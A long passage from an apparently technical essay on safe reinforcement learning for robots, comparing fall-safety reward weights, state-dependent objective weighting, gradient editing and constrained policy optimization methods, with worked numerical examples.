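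Other teams have found the same weakness in passive falls. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a humanoid that went limp had higher accelerations and joint forces than one using any of the active strategies. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 5,000 simulated falls of the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 29 joints. The peak contact force averaged 4,036 newtons when the walking policy kept running, 3,138 with damped joints and 1,279 with a trained falling policy. The trained policy's headline reduction of 68 per cent is relative to the walking policy, and the reduction is 59 per cent relative to damped joints, which is the fairer comparison.

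How well a policy does can also depend on how damage is measured. The trained policy in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had the lowest contact force and motion energy of the methods tested, but it worked the robot's joints slightly harder than holding the default pose did. An owner whose robot's motors fail more often than its outer shell might prefer the default pose.

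Strauch and colleagues trained separate policies with different weights on contact force to trace the trade-off between impact and pose. A higher weight reduced the impact but increased the joint error, and they judged that a weight of 200 gave a reasonable balance. The resulting curve shows only policies that can be found by varying the weight, so a policy in a dent of the Pareto front, like D on the ramp, would not appear on it.

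A separate test changed the sensitivities. The team treated a battery pack on the robot's back as its own part and gave it a sensitivity of 5, with 1 for everything else. It compared this policy with one that had a sensitivity of 1 everywhere:

| | All parts at 1 | Battery at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median force on the battery | 36 N | 0 N |
| Force exceeded in 5 per cent of falls | 3,322 N | 811 N |
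| Mean joint error | 0.32 rad | 0.42 rad |
| Mean orientation error | 0.11 rad | 0.16 rad |

In at least half of the falls the battery no longer touched anything, and the severe blows were about three quarters weaker. In exchange, the error rose by about six degrees per joint. One fall in twenty still hit the battery with more than 811 newtons, about five times the robot's weight, because the sensitivity makes such blows rarer but doesn't limit their force. The comparison covers only forces on the battery, so it is unclear how much of the load moved to other parts.

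The hardware trials were qualitative. The team pushed the real robot with a stick and recorded whether it reached ten poses designed by artists. The same robot was used in every experiment and showed no noticeable damage. This is encouraging, since it had previously damaged its head in falls, but the trials included no force measurements or comparison falls. If there were ten independent falls, a robot with a one-in-four chance of breaking in each would still survive all ten about one time in eighteen. The robot also relied on a motion-capture system to estimate its state, which it would not have outside the laboratory.

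Meng and colleagues measured real falls. Their policy reduced the peak impulse, which is force added up over a tenth of a second, from 367 newton-seconds with damped joints to 286. This 22 per cent reduction is much smaller than the reduction in simulated peak force. Some gap is to be expected, because a soft landing mostly spreads the force over a longer time, and the floor still has to stop the same moving body.

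They also worked on when to start falling on purpose, which *Robot Crash Course* leaves open. A small network monitors the walking robot and triggers the deliberate fall when it predicts that a fall is unavoidable, on average 0.41 seconds before impact. It misclassifies 0.06 per cent of stable moments. At fifty checks a second, independent errors at that rate would make the robot fall about every half-minute. The errors probably cluster in rough moments, since the predictor raised no false alarm when the team gently pushed the real robot. Extending the warning to 0.70 seconds raised the error rate to 0.16 per cent, so the warning time is another trade-off between protecting the robot and letting it work.

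### What the number 200 means

The effect of a weight of 200 on squared force depends on the unit of force, which the reward table doesn't list. A robot lying still on its pelvis presses on the floor with a force equal to its body weight, about 159 newtons. If the reward used newtons, the penalty for lying there would be about 5 million per step, and an offset of 50 could not keep the reward positive. In kilonewtons, the penalty would be about 5. The team presumably scaled the forces to something like kilonewtons. Switching between the two units without adjusting the weight of 200 would change the force penalty relative to the other reward terms by a factor of a million.

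Even with the unit settled, the weights of 200 for protection and 20 for the pose are hard to compare, because a blow is brief, while a wrong pose adds a penalty at every step until the episode ends. If the forces are in kilonewtons, a blow of 1,000 newtons to the pelvis that lasts one step adds a penalty of 200. If each of the 20 joints is 0.32 radians off, the pose penalty is 20 × 20 × 0.32², or about 41, per step. Five steps of that error, a tenth of a second, therefore add about as much as the blow. Letting the episode run a second longer after the landing would make the pose more important without changing any weight.

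Squared force is also only a proxy for damage. A hundred knocks of 200 newtons incur the same total penalty as one blow of 2,000, although a plastic shell might survive any number of the knocks and crack from the single blow. Meng and colleagues' penalty on joint torque better reflects how parts break. They divide each torque by the motor's maximum rated torque and penalize only the excess over 1, so the term means the same for large and small motors. The penalty does not cap torque, and the worst joint reached 2.47 times its rating on average. The team considers this tolerable because motors can usually withstand short peaks of three to five times their rating.

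The two teams also choose different sensitivities. Meng and colleagues base theirs on replacement cost and how much the robot needs each part: 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. Their formula doesn't square the force, so the penalty for a newton on the head is 2,000 times the penalty for a newton on an elbow. For the Disney robot the ratio is 4. The G1 learned to brace itself on its elbows, which its designers had marked as sturdy. The smaller robot's elbows were among the parts that broke, so giving it the G1's weights could teach it to land on fragile parts.

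Several people's decisions determine how *Robot Crash Course* weighs damage against reaching the pose. Engineers ranked the body parts by past damage and gave them weights from 1 to 4. The team chose 200 by looking at the curve of impact against joint error. The user chooses the pose but not how much damage to accept for it. Basing the weights on the cost of repairs and missed poses would make them easier to justify, at least for a theme park robot, where both cost money.

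### Force on a person's hand

*ContactRL* uses fixed weights to protect a person instead of the robot. An industrial arm picks a small object, such as a screw, out of someone's open palm, so it cannot avoid contact and has to make it gentle. At each step before contact, the arm loses its distance from the hand. On contact it earns a bonus of 500, plus a weight times a force term. The formula has separate parts for forces below and above the threshold of 50 newtons, but both simplify to

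50 − F, where F is the contact force in newtons

Each additional newton therefore lowers the reward by the same amount above the 50-newton threshold as below it, and the threshold only marks where the term turns negative. With a weight of 2 on force, a one-step contact at 60 newtons still earns 500 − 20 = 480, and the reward falls to zero only at 300 newtons.

The arm still learned to be gentle, because softer contact always scores higher. A weight of 1 on force was enough to cut violations from 52 to 13 per cent of runs, but doubling only that weight made the arm too cautious. The final reward kept the doubled weight, added terms for smooth motion and a careful approach, and had a violation rate of 0.2 per cent. Much of the last improvement may therefore come from terms that don't measure force. The final weights of 1, 2, 1 and 1 can't be compared directly, because they multiply metres,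 newtons and changes in step size.

In simulation, the tuned reward succeeded in 87 per cent of handovers. SAC-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight of the force penalty during training, had the same violation rate but succeeded in only 56 per cent. A weighted sum can thus beat constrained training on a particular task, once someone has searched for good weights. The violation rate is uncertain because the paper also reports one violation in 1,000 test episodes, which would be 0.1 per cent.

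For trials with people, the team supplemented the reward with a shield, a separate program that scales down any command that would give the arm more than 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, which limits its speed to about 0.8 metres a second. The team added the shield because the policy could not guarantee safety when its actions varied at random. In 360 handovers with twelve participants, the force stayed below 10 newtons. The shield was active throughout, so these trials cannot show how gentle the policy would have been without it.

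### Choosing the weights after training

Changing a weight in either system means training a new policy, which takes about two days for the falling robot. Finding good weights is harder when the policy must work on a real machine. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) note in *AMOR* that the reward for smooth motion typically needs a much higher weight on hardware than in simulation, and nobody knows in advance how much higher.

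*AMOR* addresses the problem of fixed reward weights by making the weights an input to the policy. Its robot learns to imitate recorded movements using seven rewards, including ones for accurate joint angles, accurate speeds and smoothness. For each training episode, the program draws seven random weights that add up to 1, gives them to the policy and uses them to score it. One network therefore learns a range of trade-offs, and after training a user can change the weights and see the robot's behaviour change immediately.

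*AMOR* does not deal with falls, but Strauch and colleagues name its approach as a next step for their robot. A user could then raise the sensitivity of a part that is close to wearing out. They could also set the head's sensitivity to zero to get a better pose, but the contact penalty would then no longer discourage the robot from hitting its head on the floor.

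## A balancing robot that navigates: weights that change with the state

A fixed weight sets the same trade-off whether the robot is upright or about to topple. In *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the weight depend on the robot's tilt. Their robot stands on two side-by-side wheels and falls over unless its motors keep it balanced. It has to reach a goal through a field of obstacles, and it controls only the torque on each wheel.

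The robot has to achieve both aims with those two torques. To drive forward, it must first lean forward by briefly rolling its wheels backward, and to brake, it must lean back. Swerving or braking too hard can tip it so far that the wheels can no longer bring it upright. Engineers usually give such robots separate components for balancing and navigating. Huang and colleagues trained a single network to do both, using a laser scanner, a tilt sensor and radio positioning.

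### A weight that follows the tilt

At every step of training, the robot receives this reward:

r = β(s) r_bal + (1 − β(s)) r_nav + r_safe

β(s) = clip(2|θ|/π, 0, 1)

Here θ is the pitch, the forward or backward tilt in radians, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The balance term r_bal is 1 minus penalties for pitch, fast pitching and spinning. The navigation term r_nav rewards the robot for approaching, facing and reaching the goal, and penalizes it for coming close to obstacles, hitting them or changing its torques abruptly. The safety term r_safe penalizes high speed, and strong acceleration when the robot is already moving fast or tilted. Balance roughly corresponds to the robot-safety cost J_C and navigation to the human return J_H, although the navigation term also covers collisions, which can damage the robot as well as whatever it hits.

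| Pitch | β(s) | Weight on balance relative to navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 rad (3°) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.14 rad (8°) | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.52 rad (30°) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.79 rad (45°) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.57 rad (90°) | 1.00 | balance only |

The two weights are equal at 45 degrees, and navigation drops out completely only when the robot is lying on the floor.

The weight β(s) can differ at every step, so no single weighting of the two returns describes what the policy is trained to maximise. Since β is used only in training, a user can't adjust the trade-off afterwards the way they can with *AMOR*.

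The changing weight also creates odd incentives. An upright robot gets no reward for balance, because β is 0. If it leans slightly, the constant 1 in r_bal starts to count, and the reward for that step rises if the navigation term is below 1. A robot that hits an obstacle while tilted at 45 degrees also receives only half of the collision penalty, which would be a poor rule if the obstacle were a person. Moving the collision penalty into r_safe would fix this. The trained robot does not seem to have exploited either incentive by leaning a lot, since its largest tilt per episode averaged only 0.14 radians in simulation.

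### How the two objectives pull on the network

Huang and colleagues measured how often balance and navigation conflict in training. At each update they computed each objective's gradient and the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. When it is negative, a small step along one gradient makes the other objective worse.

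The mean cosine was 0.211, and it was negative in 30.4 per cent of updates. The team then sorted the updates into thirds by their average β, which rises with tilt:

| Updates | Length of balance gradient relative to navigation gradient | Share in conflict | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | 36.4 | 32.4% | 0.191 |
| Medium pitch | 1.2 | 27.9% | 0.235 |
| High pitch | 1.3 | 30.8% | 0.208 |

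Tilt hardly affected how often the balance and navigation objectives conflicted, but greatly affected the relative size of their gradients. When the robot was nearly upright, the balance gradient was 36 times as long as the navigation gradient, so the robot would have learned almost nothing about reaching the goal from an unweighted sum.

Huang and colleagues' numbers suggest that in normal driving, β(s) mainly scales down a balance gradient that would otherwise dominate. They don't draw this conclusion themselves, and describe β(s) as a way to emphasize stabilization as the robot tilts further. On the real robot, the pitch averaged 0.05 radians, where β is about 0.03. If that was also typical of the low-pitch updates, the weighting cut the balance gradient from 36 times the navigation gradient to about 1.2 times. At 0.14 radians, β is about 0.09. With a ratio of 1.3 before weighting, the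 balance gradient would then be about an eighth the size of the navigation gradient, and it would be the larger of the two only beyond about 39 degrees.

The robot can stay upright with so little weight on balance because a fall ends the episode, after which the robot earns no more navigation reward. This also helps explain why the two gradients agree more often than they conflict. But the reward doesn't include the cost of repairing a fallen robot, so the owner of a fragile robot might want a larger weight on balance.

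An update's average β is high when many of the simulated robots are tilting or falling, which probably happens most often early in training. The large difference in gradient size may therefore partly reflect how much the network had already learned, rather than β itself.

### Success rates in simulation and on hardware

The main policy used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Huang and colleagues compared it with other ways of coordinating the two objectives, on one fixed obstacle map and on randomly generated maps of the highest difficulty:

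| Method | Success, fixed map | Success, hardest maps | Average largest pitch, hardest maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| β(s) set by pitch | 98% | 95% | 0.14 rad |
| β learned, depending on the state | 57% | 74% | 0.24 rad |
| β learned, without that dependence | 0% | 0% | 0.26 rad |
| β adjusted to recent progress | 0% | 0% | 0.28 rad |
| The same, without r_safe | 50% | 25% | 0.51 rad |
| Balance trained first, then navigation | 0% | 0% | not given |
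| High-level policy commanding a motor controller | 72% | 2% | 0.23 rad |
| Actions of two policies blended | 39% | 0% | 0.27 rad |

The learned weights were a weak alternative from the start, because a policy that chooses β earns the most by putting all the weight on whichever reward term is larger at that moment. A robot that stands still and sets β to 1 collects nearly the full balance reward at every step. The simpler of the two learned versions made almost no progress towards the goal, which fits this explanation.

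The version that adjusts β to recent progress uses one value for the whole episode. It ran out of time in every test until the team removed the penalties on speed and acceleration, after which it reached the goal in half of the runs on the fixed map. Its success therefore depended heavily on the other reward terms, and the sizes of those terms may suit β(s) better than they suit the methods competing with β(s). Removing the penalties also made the robot tilt much further.

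The team also tried β(s) with a second learning algorithm, DDPG, which succeeded in 92 per cent of runs on the fixed map and 70 per cent on the hardest maps. On the hardest maps the robot's largest pitch averaged 0.59 radians (34 degrees), so β(s) alone does not ensure that a robot stays close to upright. A robot can apparently also touch some obstacles and still succeed, because collisions end an episode only when they exceed a limit.

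Finally, the team ran the PPO policy on the real robot without further training. The network takes up less than 8 megabytes and runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small and inexpensive computer. The robot succeeded in 95 per cent of runs, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across repeated evaluations. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, so it is hard to judge how reliable this figure is.

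### The missing constant

None of the alternatives trains a single policy with a constant β. The blended policy uses a fixed coefficient, but only to combine the actions of two separately trained policies. If one policy outputs a forward torque to catch a fall and the other outputs a backward torque to avoid a wall, the average may do neither.

Huang and colleagues argue that a large constant weight would make the robot too cautious when upright, while a small one would protect it too little when tilted. This is plausible, but the trained robot seldom tilts far enough for β(s) to rise much above 0.09, so a constant of 0.03 would give it nearly the same reward in most steps. Strauch and colleagues' falling robot tilts much farther, and it learned with fixed weights on impact.

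Theory also gives a reason to take a constant weight seriously. Qiu and colleagues proved that constant weights are enough to reach the whole Pareto front in finite problems with stochastic policies. The proof doesn't strictly apply to a real robot, which moves through continuous states and senses only part of its surroundings. But it suggests that if people care only about the two original returns, a changing weight helps mainly by making a good policy easier to learn.

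Research on training one network for several tasks shows how much a neglected baseline can skew a comparison. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared a plain sum of the objectives with several more elaborate methods. One test was Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks on which earlier papers had reported a clear win for one of the elaborate methods. Once Kurin and colleagues stabilized the training with standard techniques, none of those methods was significantly better than the sum. They think the sum had looked weak in one earlier comparison because nobody had normalized its rewards. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) also notes that equal constant weights often match adaptive ones.

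Neither paper tested a robot that has to keep its balance, so β(s) may still have an advantage. Training the same policy with about five constant values of β between 0.01 and 0.3 would test this directly. Until someone does this, the results show that β(s) works well on this robot, but not that the weight needs to change with the state.

Pitch is also an incomplete measure of danger. A robot leaning at 0.1 radians gets the same β whether it is swinging back upright or falling fast. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that β(s) doesn't account for this difference, or for the distance to obstacles, motor limits and the point beyond which the robot can't recover. They claim no formal guarantee of safety or stability.

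### Editing the gradients

The other remedy for conflicting objectives changes the gradients computed from the rewards and leaves the rewards as they are. Gu and colleagues applied it to safe reinforcement learning in their 2024 paper on balancing reward and safety. They took the idea from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which applied it to networks that learn several tasks at once.

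Let g_H be the direction that raises the human return fastest and g_S the direction that lowers the robot-safety cost fastest. Where they conflict, the method removes the opposing part of each:

g_H⁺ = g_H − (g_H · g_S / |g_S|²) g_S

g_S⁺ = g_S − (g_S · g_H / |g_H|²) g_H

The network then moves along the average of g_H⁺ and g_S⁺.

Suppose a network has only two parameters, with g_H = (1, 0) and g_S = (−3, 4). The cosine between them is −0.6, and the safety gradient is five times as long. The table gives the rate at which each objective improves for a very small step:

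| Direction of the step | Human return | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the original gradients | −1.00 | 11.0 |
| Both gradients edited | 0.32 | 8.0 |
| Only g_H edited | −1.18 | 12.5 |
| Only g_S edited | 0.50 | 6.5 |

The plain average makes the robot worse at its task because the longer safety gradient dominates. Editing both gradients improves both objectives, while editing only one favors the objective whose gradient is left unchanged. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for training language models that reason step by step, edits only the safety gradient so that safety training doesn't damage reasoning. An engineer who cares more about preventing falls would edit only g_H.

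In a simulated task where a humanoid stands up, Gu and colleagues found that editing both gradients worked better than editing only the safety gradient. They attribute the one-sided version to *Gradient Surgery*, although that paper also describes editing each gradient against the other. Their main addition is how they connect the edit to a cost limit.

The edited step in the example equals 2 g_H + 0.56 g_S, a weighted sum with 22 per cent of the weight on safety. Kurin and colleagues prove that the rule from *Gradient Surgery* always amounts to reweighting the objectives. Gradient editing is therefore another way to change the weights, which the algorithm recalculates at each update from the gradients' lengths and the angle between them.

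This method would solve only part of the problem for Huang and colleagues' robot. The objectives conflicted in about three updates out of ten. In the others, the method would add the two gradients unchanged, and the balance gradient would still far outweigh the navigation gradient when the robot was nearly upright. The simplest fix is to divide each gradient by its length before combining them. Huang and colleagues did not include any method that edits gradients in their comparison.

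### Keeping to a limit

Editing the gradients does not by itself keep the policy within a cost limit. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both edited gradients are zero, and Kurin and colleagues prove that training then stops. This can happen whether the robot's cost is far above or far below the limit.

Gu and colleagues therefore combine the edit with a band around the limit. In one test, a simulated walking robot had a cost limit of 40 and a band from 20 to 60. When the cost was above the band, training worked only on reducing it. Within the band, training combined the reward and cost objectives and edited their gradients if they conflicted. Below the band, training worked only on increasing the reward. The band prevents the constant switching of an earlier algorithm, CRPO, which works only on increasing the reward while the policy meets the limit and only on reducing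 the cost when it doesn't. A policy could still get stuck inside the band at a cost of 55, but when the team gradually shrank the band to zero, the cost converged to 40.

This test penalized motor effort, measured by the squared motor commands. Other tasks in the same benchmark penalize the robot for leaving a healthy range of heights or angles, which is closer to the usual meaning of robot safety.

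A follow-up method, ESPO, uses the same three modes but collects more data when the gradients conflict and less when they agree. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, report that ESPO needed 22 to 36 per cent fewer samples than competing methods on five simulated tasks. They also report that 99.4 per cent of ESPO's updates worked at least partly to improve the reward, compared with 35.6 per cent for CRPO. They give a convergence rate for problems with finitely many states and actions, which the original method lacked. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) resolves the conflict earlier, during data collection, by changing which actions the robot tries.

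These methods use the angle between the gradients, but the angle doesn't reveal how far the policy is from its limit. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that distance to the update. Writing g_C for the direction in which the cost rises fastest, their rule is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

step = g_H − λ g_C

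λ = (g_H · g_C) / |g_C|² + η (J_C − d) / |g_C|

The first part of λ removes the component of g_H that would change the cost, so the robot improves at its task while its cost stays about the same. The second part pushes the cost towards the limit d, and the engineer sets the strength of that push through η. The number λ acts as the multiplier, the weight on robot-safety cost, but the algorithm recalculates it at each update.

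In the two-parameter example, g_C is (3, −4). With η = 1, λ is 0.12 when the cost is exactly at the limit and 0.22 when the cost exceeds it by 0.5. When the cost is 1 below the limit, λ is −0.08, and this negative value means that training pushes the robot towards more damage. Fan and colleagues justify this by proving, for finite problems, that if every policy that maximises the reward alone breaks the limit, then the best policy that respects it uses the whole allowance. Policy C on the ramp wasted some of its allowance, using less than half of its permitted damage.

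On one simulated navigation task, their method earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO. Its cost stayed near the limit, while the costs of CRPO and ESPO stayed well below it. The team does not claim that this ranking holds for other tasks. Their convergence proofs assume exact gradients, which are never available in real training.

Training a physical robot's policy to use the whole allowance in simulation is risky, because the policy will exceed the limit if real floors are slightly more slippery than simulated ones. The cautious policies that Fan and colleagues criticize have some margin for such errors, although nobody chose its size. With the boundary-seeking method, an engineer can choose a safety margin and defend it by setting d below the damage rate that the owner will accept.

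## A humanoid trained under a safety constraint

An engineer who sets a limit on the robot-safety cost doesn't have to choose a weight, but the training algorithm then has to find a policy that stays within the limit. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) set such a limit for a Unitree G1, the humanoid that Meng and colleagues taught to fall. The human return J_H measured how well the robot walked, squatted or crawled, and the cost J_C rose whenever the robot's body left a safe range of positions. The researchers compared their algorithm with two older ones, the multiplier method and constrained policy optimization.

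### The multiplier method

The problem is to maximise J_H while J_C stays at or below d. The multiplier method puts both parts into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_H(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ sets the penalty per unit of cost above the limit and is never negative. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound. If a policy respects the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J_H. The policy with the highest minimum L over λ is therefore the best one that respects the limit.

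The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the policy step it holds λ fixed and improves the policy. The term λd is the same for every policy, so this is ordinary training on the reward r_H − λc, a weighted sum with w = λ. In the price step it measures the policy's cost and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast the price reacts. For the box-carrying robot, let d = 0.05, η = 80 and λ start at zero, and suppose that every policy step finds the best of the four policies:

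| Update | Multiplier | Policy | Chance of damage | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 0.30 | +20 |
| 2 to 9 | 20 to 48 | B | 0.10 | +4 each time |
| 10 | 52 | C | 0.02 | −2.4 |
| 11 | 49.6 | B | 0.10 | +4 |
| 12 | 53.6 | C | 0.02 | −2.4 |
| 13 | 51.2 | C | 0.02 | −2.4 |
| 14 | 48.8 | B | 0.10 | +4 |

For the first nine updates, the robot breaks at two to six times the permitted rate because the multiplier starts too low. The multiplier then stays around 50, the weight at which policies B and C score equally. Training settles into a repeating cycle of eight updates, three of which produce B and five C. The weighted coin that met the limit exactly chose B and C in the same proportions, so the average over a cycle also meets the limit. But an engineer who stops training and keeps the last policy gets either B, under which the robot breaks twice as often as permitted,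 or C, under which it delivers 4 boxes instead of the 5.5 it averaged with the coin.

Real training changes the policy in small steps, so it doesn't jump between two gaits, but it can still oscillate. Suppose boxes delivered and damage both grow in proportion to walking speed. The multiplier climbs while damage is above the limit, so it is at its highest when damage has fallen back to the limit, and the next policy steps slow the robot much further. The multiplier then falls, but by the time it is low enough for the robot to speed up again, the robot is far slower than it needs to be. Walking speed and the multiplier behave like the position and speed of a weight on a spring. The swings die down if each increase in walking speed adds fewer boxes than the last. Choosing a small η doesn't prevent them, because damage can then rise far above the limit before the multiplier is large enough to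 slow the robot.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports such swings in simulation. Robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had a limit on the time they could spend outside a narrower safe zone. The multiplier method usually ended with a policy that met the limit, but it often corrected too much or too little before that. A four-legged robot called the ant roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, at around update 350. Its time outside the safe zone then spiked, because the multiplier needed to restrain a running ant rose faster than the method's step size let it adjust. For a simpler agent, starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of zero prevented violations but could substantially reduce the reward.

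Fixed weights worked even worse for the ant. With a weight of 1 on the cost, it collected reward but incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. The multiplier method at least searches between such values during a single training run.

### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep policies close to the limit throughout training as well as at the end. CPO carries no price over from one update to the next. Each time, it solves a small problem around the present policy:

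maximise the predicted J_H

subject to: predicted J_C ≤ d, and distance from the present policy ≤ δ

Both predictions come from runs of the present policy. For each action in those runs, the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much more reward or cost follows the action than is usual from that state. It then reweights the advantages by how often a new policy would take each action, but ignores that the new policy would also visit new states. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which presents a successor to CPO, notes that researchers often call such predictions first-order approximations, meaning that they are accurate only for small changes to the policy. CPO therefore limits how much the new policy's action probabilities can differ from the old policy's, as measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The policies within this limit form the "trust region".

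For a neural network, CPO replaces both predictions with linear approximations and uses them to calculate the best step and the matching multiplier. It then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy both conditions. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost. For extra safety, the team added to the cost a learned estimate of the chance that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state.

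In the team's tests, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and generally held it there better than the multiplier method did, without giving up reward. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It states that the cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in the state where it is largest. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400 ε. If a step can cost at most 1, no policy's discounted cost can exceed 100, so the bound says nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would respect the limit every time, but they expect its steps to be too small for practical training.

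### Safety Gym and the first real robots

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tests for such algorithms. It has 18 simulated environments, each with a reward for the task and separate costs for hazards, and it rearranges the hazards at the start of every episode so that a robot can't memorise a safe route. Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a fair comparison needs the average cost over all of training as well as the final policy's reward and cost, because the final policy's results don't show how many robots an algorithm would have broken during training.

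To the team's surprise, CPO did poorly in these environments compared with multiplier methods. Achiam had helped invent CPO, so he had no reason to favour that result. It suggests that CPO's approximations can hurt performance more in practice than an oscillating multiplier does.

Ray and colleagues also answer the objection that a constraint may only move the problem of specifying what people want, since someone still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong. They reply that learning algorithms can infer costs from human data just as they infer rewards, and that a rule against hitting people carries over from one assembly job to the next, while a reward for assembling a particular product doesn't. The objection is weaker for a robot's own safety, because sensors can detect most falls and overloads. It still applies fully to J_H, which a constraint on damage doesn't change.

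Achiam and colleagues' robots and those in Safety Gym existed only in simulation, but by 2025 constrained policies were running on real legged robots. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) taught Sony's Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs and wheels, to stand up from random starting poses. They set the reward to zero and defined the whole task through limits. Each leg had to end within a thousandth of a radian and a millimetre of its target, the body had to end level and never touch the floor, the robot had to stay upright, and no hip could turn faster than 2 radians a second. The multipliers served as weights, which the algorithm tuned automatically.

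The policy worked in simulation and, without further training, on the real robot, while policies trained with five hand-written rewards failed to reach the standing pose. Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that every reward would fail. The five rewards covered only the pose and falling over, so the comparison changes both what the robot learned from and how the algorithm weighted it. Several limits, including the one on body contact, are zero. Costs can't be negative, so the multipliers for these limits can rise during training but never fall.

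Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, put a constrained policy on a G1 robot that uses a laser scanner to find its way among obstacles. They set a limit of zero on the robot's costs for coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle, exceeding a joint's range and colliding with itself. Their algorithm, P3O, subtracts a fixed weight times any cost above the limit. With a limit of zero, this applies to the whole cost, so P3O is close to an ordinary weighted sum, and an engineer still has to choose the weights. Human comfort has no formal limit like the one on the robot's joints. Instead, the reward includes comfort terms, such as keeping about 1.2 metres away from people and not rushing straight at them, which are weighed against walking speed.

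### The nearest permitted step

Mestres and colleagues use a method called robust safe gradient flow. As before, g_H and g_C are the directions that raise the human return and the robot-safety cost fastest. The method takes the step nearest to g_H that keeps the cost from worsening too fast:

minimise |ξ − g_H|²

subject to: a (J_C − d) + g_C · ξ + (b/2) |ξ|² ≤ 0

new parameters = old parameters + h ξ

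Here ξ is the step before scaling, h is the step size, and a and b are positive constants. The product g_C · ξ is the rate at which the cost changes along the step. When the policy is below its limit, the first term is negative and the cost is allowed to rise, but the maximum rate shrinks as the policy nears the limit. At the limit the cost must not rise, and above it the cost must fall at a rate of at least a times the excess. The term with b adds a margin for long steps, because the gradient predicts their effect less accurately.

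The two-parameter example from the discussion of gradient editing had g_H = (1, 0) and g_C = (3, −4). With a = b = 1, the method takes these steps:

| Cost | Step ξ | Rate of change in human return | Rate of change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 below the limit | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 below the limit | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| At the limit | (0.54, 0.46) | 0.54 | −0.25 |
| 1 above the limit | (0.39, 0.61) | 0.39 | −1.26 |
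| 5 above the limit | (−0.26, 1.26) | −0.26 | −5.83 |

When the cost is well below the limit, the robot optimizes only the human return. Near the limit, it still improves at its task, but more slowly. Far above the limit, it accepts a worse task score to reduce the cost. Fan and colleagues' boundary-seeking rule raises the cost of a policy that is too safe, but this rule lets the cost rise only if that increases the human return.

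The permitted steps fill a ball centred on −g_C/b. The ball shrinks as the cost rises, and in the example it vanishes when the cost exceeds the limit by more than 12.5. The algorithm then takes the step −g_C/b, chosen only to lower the cost.

The rule keeps a safe policy safe if the gradients are exact and h is small enough. A step of hξ changes the cost by h g_C · ξ plus a correction for curvature. The constraint holds the first part to at most −ah (J_C − d) − (bh/2)|ξ|², and with a small h the term in b outweighs the correction. This leaves

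J_C(new) − d ≤ (1 − ah) (J_C(old) − d)

A policy that starts below the limit therefore stays below it, and any excess shrinks by at least the fraction ah at every update. The multiplier method does not guarantee this for its intermediate policies.

The team starts from PPO, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues used for their balancing robot. PPO first calculates its usual update, ignoring the safety constraint. If the resulting step satisfies the constraint, the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest permitted step, and may halve that step up to four times if it would change the policy too much. Because the safety rule only checks and corrects the updates of an ordinary training algorithm, it is easy to add to existing software.

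### Four tasks

In the walking task, the G1 walks forward with a fixed gait and must keep its base at least 0.67 metres above the floor. The base may tilt up to 0.35 radians (20 degrees) sideways and 0.5 radians (29 degrees) forwards or backwards. The robot must also keep its centre of pressure inside its support polygon. The centre of pressure is the point where the floor's combined push acts on the feet, and the support polygon is the outline around the points where the feet touch the floor. A robot starts to tip over when its centre of pressure reaches the edge of the polygon.

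Each step outside this safe set adds a penalty of almost 1, while a safe step reduces the total by at most 0.0002. If the expected total is limited to zero, with no discounting, a policy that meets the constraint stays safe for a whole ten-second episode at least 90 per cent of the time. The method can also constrain such a probability directly, but this tended to stall learning, perhaps because a single result for a whole episode gives the robot too little information about what it did wrong.

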